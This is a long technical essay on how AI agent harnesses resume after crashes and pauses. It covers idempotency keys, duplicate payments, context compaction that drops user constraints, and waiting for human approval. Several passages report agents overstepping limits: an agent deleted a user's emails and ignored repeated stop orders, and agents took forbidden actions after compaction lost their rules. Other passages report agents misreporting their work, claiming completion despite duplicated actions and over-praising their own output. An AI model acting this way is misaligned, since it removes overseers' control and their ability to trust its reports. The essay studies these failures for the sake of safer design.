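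Anthropic then split the system into a session log, a harness and a sandbox, each of which can fail without stopping the others. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and receiving text. If the container dies, the harness passes the failure to Claude as a tool-call error. If Claude retries the call, the system builds a new container from a standard recipe. The recipe alone would not restore edits that existed only in the old container, so the stored sandbox state also matters.

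The harness can fail just as safely, because it writes each event to the log as it works, using a function called `emitEvent`. Suppose it crashes on Tuesday at 09:30, just after recording that a test had failed:

1. The system starts a new harness with `wake(sessionId)`.
2. The new harness fetches the session's log with `getSession(id)`.
3. It continues from the last event, so Claude receives the failed test result and chooses what to do about it.

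The edited code is still in the sandbox, which did not crash. The new harness needs only the log, whereas a Temporal worker reruns old code until it catches up. A newer version of the harness can therefore take over a session that an older one began. How much of the log to put into the context window is a separate decision. The drawback of resuming this way is that Claude may choose a different next action than it would have before the crash, though this rarely matters after a failed test.

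The separation also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container, even if it never used one. Once the harness could call Claude before a container existed, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%.

Restarting is difficult when the log ends with Claude's request to run the migration and no result. The old harness may have crashed before sending the command, while the database was carrying it out, or after the database had finished, and the log is the same in all three cases. The migration may run twice if the new harness sends the command again, or never run if it doesn't.

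### Side effects and idempotency keys

Durable execution can also repeat an action that has already finished. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that finishes an activity and crashes just before reporting it. The log has no record of the completion, so Temporal runs the activity again. Temporal guarantees that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, although the action itself may happen several times.

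Developers can choose whether an interrupted step runs again, which is better for reading a file, or stops with an error, which is usually better for sending money. By default, the workflow software from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs an interrupted step again, so the step happens at least once. It can instead record that a step is starting before running it, and report an error if the step is interrupted. This prevents a repeat within one attempt, but a retry rule can still start another attempt. A developer who wants the step to run at most once therefore has to turn off retries as well, and someone then has to find out whether the interrupted step took effect.

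An idempotency key lets a program retry a request without repeating the action. For example, a program sends a unique key with its request to charge a customer $50. The payment service finds no earlier request with that key, so it stores the key and charges the card. If the reply gets lost, the program sends the request again with the same key, and the service finds the stored key and does not charge the card again. This works only if the service checks the key. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the activity, which stay the same when a worker retries.

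Keys also expire. Stripe, a payments company, may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and after that treats a request with the same key as new. An agent that waits for people can easily exceed this limit. If a charge times out at 10:00 on Tuesday and a person tells the agent at 15:00 on Wednesday to try again, the key might no longer prevent a second charge. In *Advanced error handling*, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request.

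### When a restored agent writes a different request

All of this assumes that a retry sends the same request as before. An ordinary program restarted from the same state usually does this, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to a duplicate payment.

A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then contacts another service to confirm the receipt, but gets a malformed reply and crashes. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it makes up a new reference and sends the transfer again. The bank checks for duplicates by comparing references, so it finds no match and pays Bob another $500, and both payments look legitimate in its records.

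Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test was small and used only one model, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where it would cause trouble. But the comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicate payments, rather than a general tendency of the model to pay twice. Using the model's least random setting would not reliably help, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

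Replay avoids this accident if the log already holds the first transfer and its result. Having the harness create the reference can also prevent it. If the restored model then changed the amount but the harness kept the old key, Stripe would return an error, because it compares a repeated request's details with those of the original.

The harness still has to recognise when a restored agent is repeating an earlier request. A key based on the action's position would change if the agent checked the account balance first this time, making the transfer its fifth action instead of its fourth. A key based on the wording would change if the agent wrote "rent, June" instead of "June rent".

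*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the system has to record which real-world action each request refers to. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school authorises payment to a supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored files contain no trace of the payment, so the agent could buy a second laptop. To prevent this, the system needs a record that the agent cannot edit and that a restore does not roll back. The paper proves that a list of all calls and authorisations is not enough without the links between them, since "approve purchase" might refer to the old purchase or a new one.

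ACRFence is a proposal for finding those links automatically. It would log every irreversible tool call and, after a restore, have a second language model compare new calls with old ones. If only a reference or a timestamp had changed, the agent would receive the recorded reply and the payment would not be repeated. If the recipient had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng, Yang and their co-authors had not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call, for example by treating an intended second payment of $500 to Bob as a repeat of the first.

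### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan's *Resume Means Resume*, published in August 2026, asks what developers should be able to expect when a framework offers to resume a run. It sets out six properties:

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the state it had reached | An agent that has finished its draft continues with that draft, not an empty file |
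| Effect exactly-once | A completed outside action does not happen again in the same branch | A crash does not cause a second confirmation email |
| Fork determinism | A new branch follows the new answer | Someone returns to a question, changes "yes" to "no", and the new branch acts on "no" |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed state | It raises an error if a list of addresses contains an empty value |
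| Consume-once | Only one reply can use up a pause | An engineer clicks "approve" twice and the migration runs once |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved records lead to the same recovery decision | Two recoveries from one log agree on which steps to skip |

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. If "yes" arrives twice, the second message may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a request to try the same decision again in a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can always handle both cases correctly unless the message carries a mark that distinguishes them, such as a number for each new branch.

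Khan then tested five frameworks with short scripted programs and kept a separate record of the actions that actually happened. Not every framework supported every test.

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated completed work after a crash, though not after an ordinary pause; ignored a changed answer; saved malformed state without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work after a restore |
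| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed when the pause fell between two steps; when it fell inside a step, repeated the code before the pause, as its documentation warns |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the tests that applied, but leaves the developer to store the state |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

According to CrewAI's documentation, a run can resume "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, the program finished one step, saved a checkpoint and failed in the next step. After the restore, CrewAI ran the finished step again. It had also rebuilt the program's state from the initial values, so the final total was correct and only the separate record showed the repeat. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

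LangGraph's result depended on how the run stopped. In one test, a run with two tasks saved data five times, and Khan killed the process after a different save each time. LangGraph reran completed work in all four cases where the run was unfinished. It also mishandled changed answers. When Khan answered "true" and then returned to the same question and answered "false", LangGraph acted on "true" both times. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with real Claude models, as one would expect if the fault is in the framework.

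Khan also killed processes while they were waiting for a person's answer, in the three frameworks that support such a pause. The pending question survived every time, and the action ran once after the answer arrived. On these results, the delivery-address agent is at greater risk of losing or repeating work during its 100 active minutes than during its 29-hour wait.

### One approval, several actions

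A paused run can repeat an action if the approval it is waiting for arrives twice. A company may have several processes ready to resume paused runs, and a repeated webhook can deliver the same approval to two of them. LangGraph correctly ignored a second approval that came after the run had finished. But when two processes delivered the same approval at the same time, LangGraph performed the approved action twice in all ten trials and reported no error.

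More processes caused more duplicate actions. With 16 processes, the action happened 16 times in every trial, on both databases Khan tried. Across 400 trials with between 2 and 16 processes, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400. LangGraph's saved state showed only one branch afterwards, so someone checking it would not have found the duplicates.

The approved step can run more than once because LangGraph does not durably record the answer as used until the step has finished. Any process that checks before then finds the run still waiting for an answer and begins the step too. A slower step leaves more time for duplicates. When Khan made the step last two seconds and spread four approvals over up to a second, all four took effect. A step that waits for a payment service or a model's reply could easily last that long.

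Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval before it runs anything. The process tries to insert a row for that pause into a database that all the processes share. The database accepts only one such row, so one process proceeds and the others get an error. In an earlier version, processes made their claim when saving the answer, but LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so the losing process got its error only after its action had taken effect. Moving the claim to when a process loads the paused run fixed this. The action then happened exactly once in each of ten trials on each database, and in each of ten trials with processes on two computers.

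The repair is an optional add-on, partly because LangGraph uses the same function to inspect a paused run and to resume it. Inspecting a run can use up the approval unless the program marks the request as an inspection. Any system that claims before acting also needs a rule for what happens if the process that made the claim crashes before it acts.

Developers could use a durable-execution system instead. When Khan ran the same kind of task on one called DBOS, it passed all his tests but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval. Khan wrote the six properties, the tests and the repair himself, and he tested particular versions from July 2026. His results show that these failures can happen and can be reproduced, but they don't measure how often the failures occur in commercial use.

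### What only the outside service can guarantee

A framework can provide most of the six properties by itself, because they concern records it controls. It can save valid checkpoints, continue from the right state, and let only one process use an approval. It cannot make an outside action happen exactly once without help from the service that performs it.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much this help matters. Nine language models carried out tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases on six simulated services, which sometimes failed in the middle of a request. The full study covered 25,930 runs and kept a hidden record of what actually happened in each.

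When a service had completed a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. They duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. Checking did not help when the timed-out request was still on its way. The agent found no sign of the request and sent it again, and then both took effect. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of those runs. They also did so in 74% of runs where the network delivered a request twice, because they received no error to warn them.

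Li proves that checking cannot fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose one request has disappeared and another will take effect in two hours. Until then, the agent can't tell them apart, so if it would resend a lost request after one hour, it will also resend the delayed one. It could know how long to wait only if the delay had a known limit, and few services publish one. In tests with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, agents following a rule to wait an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84% of runs, but the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted idempotency keys, agents avoided duplicates in 92% of runs and took less than a minute.

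Keys helped with other faults too. Most of the original services in Li's tests did not accept keys. When all of them did, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%, and agents used the keys in 98% of runs without a reminder. In the tests with delayed requests, no agent that retried with its original key caused a duplicate. This does not contradict the ten duplicate payments to Bob, because Li's agents could copy the key from their first request, which was still in the context window, whereas the restored agent had lost that request. The key therefore needs to be stored where a restore will not remove it.

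The harness can also make things worse. When it automatically retried failed requests without showing the model the errors, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model had no chance to check whether the original request had taken effect.

If a service doesn't accept a key and offers no way to check what it has done, the agent's safest option is to stop and ask a person who can find out. In Li's tests, the strongest models did this in 87% of the runs where a request's outcome was unclear and couldn't be checked. They caused duplicates more often with services they could check (28% to 31%, compared with 13%), because they often checked too early and trusted the result. The simulated person in these tests always knew the outcome, but a real colleague may not. People also can't rely on the agent to tell them when to investigate, since agents reported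 the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

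## How an agent recovers its understanding of the task after a gap

A harness can restore a run exactly and still leave the model without the information it needs to continue. When the database engineer approves the migration on Wednesday, every file and log entry from Tuesday may be intact, but the agent can act only on the text that the harness puts into its context window. After a gap, that text might be the whole conversation, a summary of it, or a note the agent wrote before stopping.

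### What has to survive

Suppose the developer in the delivery-address example told the agent on Monday to leave the checkout page alone. On Tuesday the developer answered its question with "no, the warehouse has already printed the labels for those orders". By Wednesday the agent needs five kinds of information:

| What must survive | In this task | Where it exists outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
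| The goal | Customers can save a second delivery address | In the issue |
| Limits on the work | Leave the checkout page alone | Nowhere |
| Decisions and their reasons | Orders awaiting dispatch keep the old address, because their labels are printed | The code contains the decision but not the reason |
| Work done and checked | The code is finished and passed its tests on Tuesday | The code is in the repository, but the test result may not be |
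| Questions awaiting an answer | Whether the migration may run | In the request sent to the engineer |

If an agent no longer has its request in context when the engineer replies "approved", it has to guess what the engineer meant. If the reason for Tuesday's decision is missing, the agent may notice that orders awaiting dispatch ignore the new address, mistake this for a bug and change it. The agent can replace a missing test result in a few minutes by running the tests again. Losing the instruction about the checkout page is the most dangerous, because nothing in the repository would show that the developer gave it.

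### A stored log is not the model's context

The session log in Claude Managed Agents can grow far longer than the context window, so Claude sees only part of it at a time. According to Anthropic, Claude and its harness can call `getEvents()` to fetch part of the log by position, such as the events just before a particular action.

The usual ways of shortening a context permanently discard text, though nobody knows in advance which details later steps will need. The agent can recover a removed message only if another component stored it. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, describes keeping the log as the remedy. In an example accompanying the talk, an agent's context after compaction contains only "Parser changes attempted; tests ran." The log still contains the result of a test that failed, so the agent can look it up.

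The agent needs a reason to look, though, and nothing in that summary suggests that a test failed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of the remedy. Before each compaction, the harness saved the entire conversation to a file and included the file's location in the summary. This did not raise any model's score on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with the file, compared with 0.38 without it.

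### Keeping the full transcript, and what a long pause costs

The simplest way to carry a task across a gap is to send the model the whole conversation again, which preserves every limit and reason stated in it. This stops working when the conversation outgrows the context window, and models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. The transcript can also hide how much time has passed. For example, if test results arrive on Tuesday and an approval arrives 29 hours later on Wednesday, the two appear next to each other, and the transcript doesn't show the gap unless the harness adds timestamps.

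Resending a long transcript is cheap only while the provider has it cached, meaning that the provider has kept the result of processing the text and doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic sells caches that last five minutes or one hour. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists caches that last 30 minutes or 12 hours, with the longer one costing twice as much to write. Both waits in the delivery-address task would last longer than any of these caches.

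The table shows the cost of the first request after a pause, calculated from the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It assumes the shorter cache duration each company offers and excludes the cost of the model's reply.

| Context and state of the cache | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens, still cached | $0.04 | $0.20 |
| 200,000 tokens, expired | $2.00 | $2.50 |
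| 900,000 tokens, still cached | $0.18 | $1.80 |
| 900,000 tokens, expired | $9.00 | $22.50 |

An expired cache makes the request 50 times as expensive with Claude and 12.5 times as expensive with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also doubles its rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens. If the delivery-address agent has 200,000 tokens in its context, reading Wednesday's approval costs about $2, which hardly matters for a single wait. But an agent that wakes every two hours with that context would cost $24 a day before doing any work.

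Summarising before the pause is much cheaper. While the cache is still valid, Claude could read the 200,000 tokens for $0.04 and write a 4,000-token summary for $0.16. Reading the summary on Wednesday would cost $0.04 more, bringing the total to $0.24. A company that pays for many paused sessions therefore has a financial reason to discard text that the agent will need when it resumes.

In 2026, Anthropic ran into trouble with a change to how Claude Code resumes idle sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change on March 26 that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that without the change, in an extreme case, a user with 900,000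 tokens in context who stepped away for an hour would use up a large part of their usage limit with the next message (InfoQ, 2026).

After a session had been idle, a bug made Claude Code keep clearing the agent's reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept its tool calls and their results but had less and less of the reasoning behind them, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The clearing also caused further cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

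### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long context with a summary so that work can continue in a fresh one. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. After each turn, OpenCode compares the number of tokens in the context with a limit. Most harnesses set this at 90 to 95% of the window.
2. When the context reaches the limit, OpenCode asks the model to summarise its work so far.
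3. OpenCode starts a fresh context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The next compaction summarises a context that begins with the previous summary, so a detail that one summary omits is also missing from later ones.

Salle and colleagues tested how much compacting an agent's context harms its work. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether OpenCode compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. At the lower limit, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, was more sensitive to the limit on PaperBench, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 or more.

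None of the tested alternatives beat an ordinary summary written by the model doing the task, and some were much worse for particular models. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Opus 4.6 did about as well on PaperBench as it had with its own, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Removing earlier reasoning before summarising caused the same drop in GPT-5.4 and no clear drop in the other two models. A developer who tests a cheaper method on one model can't assume that it will work on another.

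The scores probably stayed stable largely because of the tasks chosen. The objective never changes, no user adds anything during the task, and the agent's progress is in files that it can reread. In the delivery-address task, the agent could recover the code by rereading files, but not the developer's instruction about the checkout page.

Some developers now train models to work through compaction. According to Salle and colleagues, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer with reinforcement learning that includes the model's own summaries. The research project ReSum trains a separate summarising model, then trains the agent to continue from its summaries. In a third system, SelfCompact, the model decides when and how to compact. Salle and colleagues suggest that similar training might explain why the million-token models coped better than GPT-5.3-Codex, though newer models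 may just write better summaries.

Training of this kind should teach a model to keep whatever helps it earn the reward. If the reward depends only on the finished program, the model gains nothing by keeping an instruction about how to write it.

### Anthropic's handoff notes and task files

An agent can write down what the next session needs to know instead of relying on a summary. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes adding such notes to a harness that already had compaction. Without the notes, even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to produce a finished web application over many context windows when given only a short prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

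The agent failed in two ways. Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened and repair the application. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application already existed, and declare the job done.

In Anthropic's solution, the agent first prepares the project in an initialising session. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress file called `claude-progress.txt`, and a list of features with test steps for each. It also makes a first commit, a saved version of the code with a description. For the claude.ai clone, the agent listed more than 200 features, such as a button that opens a new conversation, and marked them all as failing.

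Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe what each later session does:

1. It reads the progress file, starts the application and checks that the basics work.
2. It picks one feature that still fails.
3. It builds the feature and tests it in a browser.
4. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
5. If any features remain, another session begins with an empty context.

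An agent that works on one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context halfway through a feature. A long list of failing features also makes it harder for the agent to conclude that the project is finished. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models overwrote JSON less often than ordinary text.

These files preserve the goal and the finished work well, but the list has no field for limits or unanswered questions. That suited a build where nobody was answering questions. In the delivery-address task, the agent's note on Tuesday at 10:00 would also need the instruction about the checkout page, the reason for leaving dispatched orders alone, and the exact migration awaiting approval.

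When notes fail, it is usually because they pass on the writer's mistakes. Wilson mentions that the early initialising sessions could list hundreds of features, which forced later sessions to implement mistaken design decisions. A feature marked as passing may also be broken if its test is inadequate.

### The planner, generator and evaluator

In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The new harness therefore divided the job among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator used it in a browser and graded it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and the agreement for one stage listed 27 criteria.

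Even a separate evaluator was too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, judged them unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

The engineer compared this harness with a single agent by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent harness produced a working program but cost more than 20 times as much. Prabaker and Wilson put that run at about six hours and $200. Because this was one comparison on one task, it illustrates how the method works but is weaker evidence of how much it helps in general.

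The follow-up harness also dropped the context resets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed. A reset ends the session and starts an agent with an empty context and a handoff note, whereas compaction continues the same session from a summary. Compaction alone had not stopped Sonnet 4.5 from rushing, but it was enough with Opus 4.5, and the entire build ran as one session. Prabaker dates the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. Although resets were no longer needed to prevent rushing, Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries still lose information and drift.

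### Memory that an agent can search

A memory store can hold notes from many sessions. The agent can look up only the notes it needs, which keeps its context short. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude a directory of files that it can create, read, change and delete, and the files remain after a session ends. A memory store suits facts that stay useful after a task is finished, such as a company's rule for naming database tables.

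As with the log, the agent has to look in the right place for its notes. A wrong note can also do more harm than a missing one, because the agent may repeat the mistake every time it reads the note. Martin describes Claude playing a Pokémon game and saving an incorrect note about its location. Claude then fell through a trapdoor in all five attempts that used the note. Without memory, it made little progress but did not keep repeating that error.

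Anthropic addresses this with dreaming, a process that its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced in May as a research preview. At scheduled times, the system reviews past sessions and the memory store, then revises the store's entries. In Martin's example, dreaming corrected the location, and Claude avoided the trapdoor. Martin calls the result anecdotal but reports improvements in other evaluations too. He also found that agents did worse when developers specified in advance which categories of memory to save.

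### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting anyway. She ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its notes to itself read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to stop it in person.

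In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. This fits the sequence of events, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new messages telling it to stop. Yue was also unsure why the agent had been so eager. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

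Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. They then compacted its context at 100,000 tokens and sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

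The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can also change the goal. In one session the paper describes, the request to suggest deletions had become a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

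### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints, such as showing a draft before sending any email, into long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived compaction. Far more survived in shorter contexts, with about 90% surviving at 10,000 tokens in one set of records. Survival also rose when a constraint was marked as important (from 9% to 22% in one setup) or placed near the end. Constraints on how to carry out the work survived least often.

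Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. The two studies tested different conditions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and many of their contexts were separate conversations joined together, with a constraint that had little to do with the surrounding text. The coding sessions came from people using Claude Code, whose constraints often described what the agent was building. The 81% is probably closer to what a user of a leading coding agent should expect, at least after one compaction.

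That average covers large differences between kinds of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, such as the developer's request not to change the checkout page.

Summaries also tend to omit more of the task's rules as a run goes on. Salle and colleagues measured this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't see. To prevent cheating, three rules forbid agents from copying the original program, building on it or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

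The harness had explicitly prompted the model for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model summarises what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. In their ProgramBench runs, the cheating they observed began before the first compaction, so the runs do not show that forgetting caused it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more directly how compaction affects an agent's behaviour. In one scenario, a company forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company. The agent works on other things, the harness compacts its context, and a user then asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Across seven models and nine such rules, the agents never broke a rule that was still in the context. After compaction, they took the forbidden action in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received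 the rule.

Three other language models judged by majority vote whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted runs. The agents broke no rules in the 18 runs where it did, and broke them in 40% of the other 63. A careful agent can also break a rule because another model wrote its summary. When Chen had models continue from one another's summaries, the violation rate was 7% to 13% with GLM-5.1's summaries, whichever model acted on them, and 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's.

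Chen deliberately used very short summaries. Summaries of 300 words kept 88% of the rules, but those of 15 words kept only 23%. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing secrets, rose by only 6. Models refuse many requests to break general safety rules without any instruction, whereas they can learn a company's email policy only from the context.

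### Keeping constraints out of the summary

These results suggest storing constraints separately from the text that the harness summarises. In a smaller test by Chen, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, but raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction. Chen also had the harness reinsert the rule after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

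Something still has to identify the constraints, and Wang and colleagues used a small language model for this. It read each user message and added any constraint to a register, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Agents chose between two answers in that test, so 54% was close to chance.

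The small model read only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent had opened. A register also needs a way to remove constraints. Otherwise, if the developer allowed changes to the checkout page on Wednesday, Monday's instruction would keep coming back after every compaction.

An agent can fail to follow a constraint even when the text of it is preserved, as in the 13 sessions where deletions occurred after Wang and colleagues had repeated the instruction. To enforce an instruction like Yue's, a harness could block every request to delete an email until a person approved it, regardless of what the agent's context contained.

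## Questions, approvals and permissions that wait for a person

If a harness blocks every deletion until a person allows it, the agent has to wait for that person. Agents also wait for answers, approvals and reviews. On Monday at 17:40, the agent in the delivery-address example had a question because it lacked information about orders awaiting dispatch. On Tuesday at 10:00, it needed an approval because it knew which migration to run but had no authority to run it. If the team reads new code before merging it, the code also waits for a review, in which a person judges work the agent has already done.

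Answering an agent's question does not give it permission to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that treats answers and permission separately. When a customer asks to cancel something, the agent may ask why, but the reply only gives the reason. If company policy allows the cancellation, a separate program shows the customer the exact action and its consequences. The customer can authorise it only by replying "CONFIRM", and each confirmation works once. If the action changes, the customer has to confirm again.

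Ordinary conversation blurs this distinction. Suppose the developer had answered Monday's question with "no, the labels are printed, but otherwise go ahead". The agent could take "go ahead" as permission for the migration, even though the developer may have no right to give it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's actions against formally verified rules, but the verification does not cover the step that turns conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model took the place of the confirmation screen, and its mistakes could record consent that nobody had given.

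### What the agent can do in the meantime

While a question is pending, the agent can stop, do other work, or state an assumption and continue. On Monday evening, the agent could have assumed that orders awaiting dispatch keep the old address, noted this at the top of its pull request, and finished the code by 18:30. The database engineer would then have had the migration request before work began on Tuesday. The developer's answer on Tuesday confirmed the assumption. A wrong assumption would have wasted up to 50 minutes of the agent's work, and more if the developer had overlooked the note.

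However likely the engineer is to agree, the agent has no authority to change the live database until they approve. While it waits, it can test the migration on a copy or write a script to undo it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design in which the system saves the complete request and gives the agent an identifier and an estimated waiting time. The agent can then take on other tasks or plan an alternative. After approval, the system runs the action with the saved parameters, so the agent can't alter them during the wait, but they may be out of date by then.

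While a review is pending, the agent can start on another issue. If the new work builds on the unreviewed code, a rejection may mean redoing both.

People can respond to an agent's request with edits or comments as well as a yes or no. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain lets an approver edit an action's parameters before approving it, and people who review plans by the coding agent Devin can attach comments. When an approver edits an action, the harness has to run the edited version and show the agent what changed, or the agent will continue as if its original request had gone through.

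### How protocols represent the wait

When an agent works with software from another company, both sides need a common way to record that a task is waiting. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced for agents that delegate work to one another, does this with task states. Version 1.0 has nine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent that needs more information puts the task in the input-required state, asks its question and resumes when the answer arrives. The caller can reconnect hours later using the task's identifier, according to a guide from VIPS. Version 1.0 also has an auth-required state, for tasks that can't continue without authentication.

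The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. The agent's side is the client and the tool's side is the server. Its version of July 28, 2026 changed how a server asks the user for something, a process MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the new sequence:

1. The client asks the server to do something, such as run a migration.
2. The server replies with the status "input_required", a question for the user, and usually a block of saved state. The request then ends, and the server doesn't have to remember anything.
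3. The client puts the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original request again, with the answer and the unchanged block.

The saved state passes through the client, where someone could alter or copy it. If it affects permissions, the server must be able to detect changes and reject them. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the state. An answer could still be used more than once, so a server that needs to prevent this has to keep its own record. A short expiry suits an answer that takes a minute, but if the answer took 29 hours, the state would probably have expired and the server would have to ask again.

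Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, suits longer waits. The server returns a task identifier, and the client checks on the task periodically. If the server needs an answer, the task's status becomes "input_required". Each question has its own key, and the server should ignore answers to questions it has already resolved or replaced, so that a late "yes" to one request doesn't count as a "yes" to a later one.

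Tasks can also expire. One example in the specification gives a task a lifetime of one hour, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. With that setting, the server could have deleted the migration request by 11:00 on Tuesday. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but may finish the work anyway.

MCP uses the status "input_required" both for a missing username and for permission to change a database. It has no separate status for finished work that awaits review. The application has to track which kind of answer it is waiting for.

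### What a late "yes" authorises

On Wednesday at 15:00, the engineer opens a request that the agent wrote on Tuesday at 10:00. The request describes the migration as planned on Tuesday and assumes the database is still in the same state. If the plan or the database has changed since then, the engineer may approve something different from what will happen.

In a time-of-check to time-of-use error, a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of such errors in language-model agents. Of their 66 tasks with simulated banking, travel and office tools, 56 contained a step that relied on information the agent had read earlier, which could have changed since.

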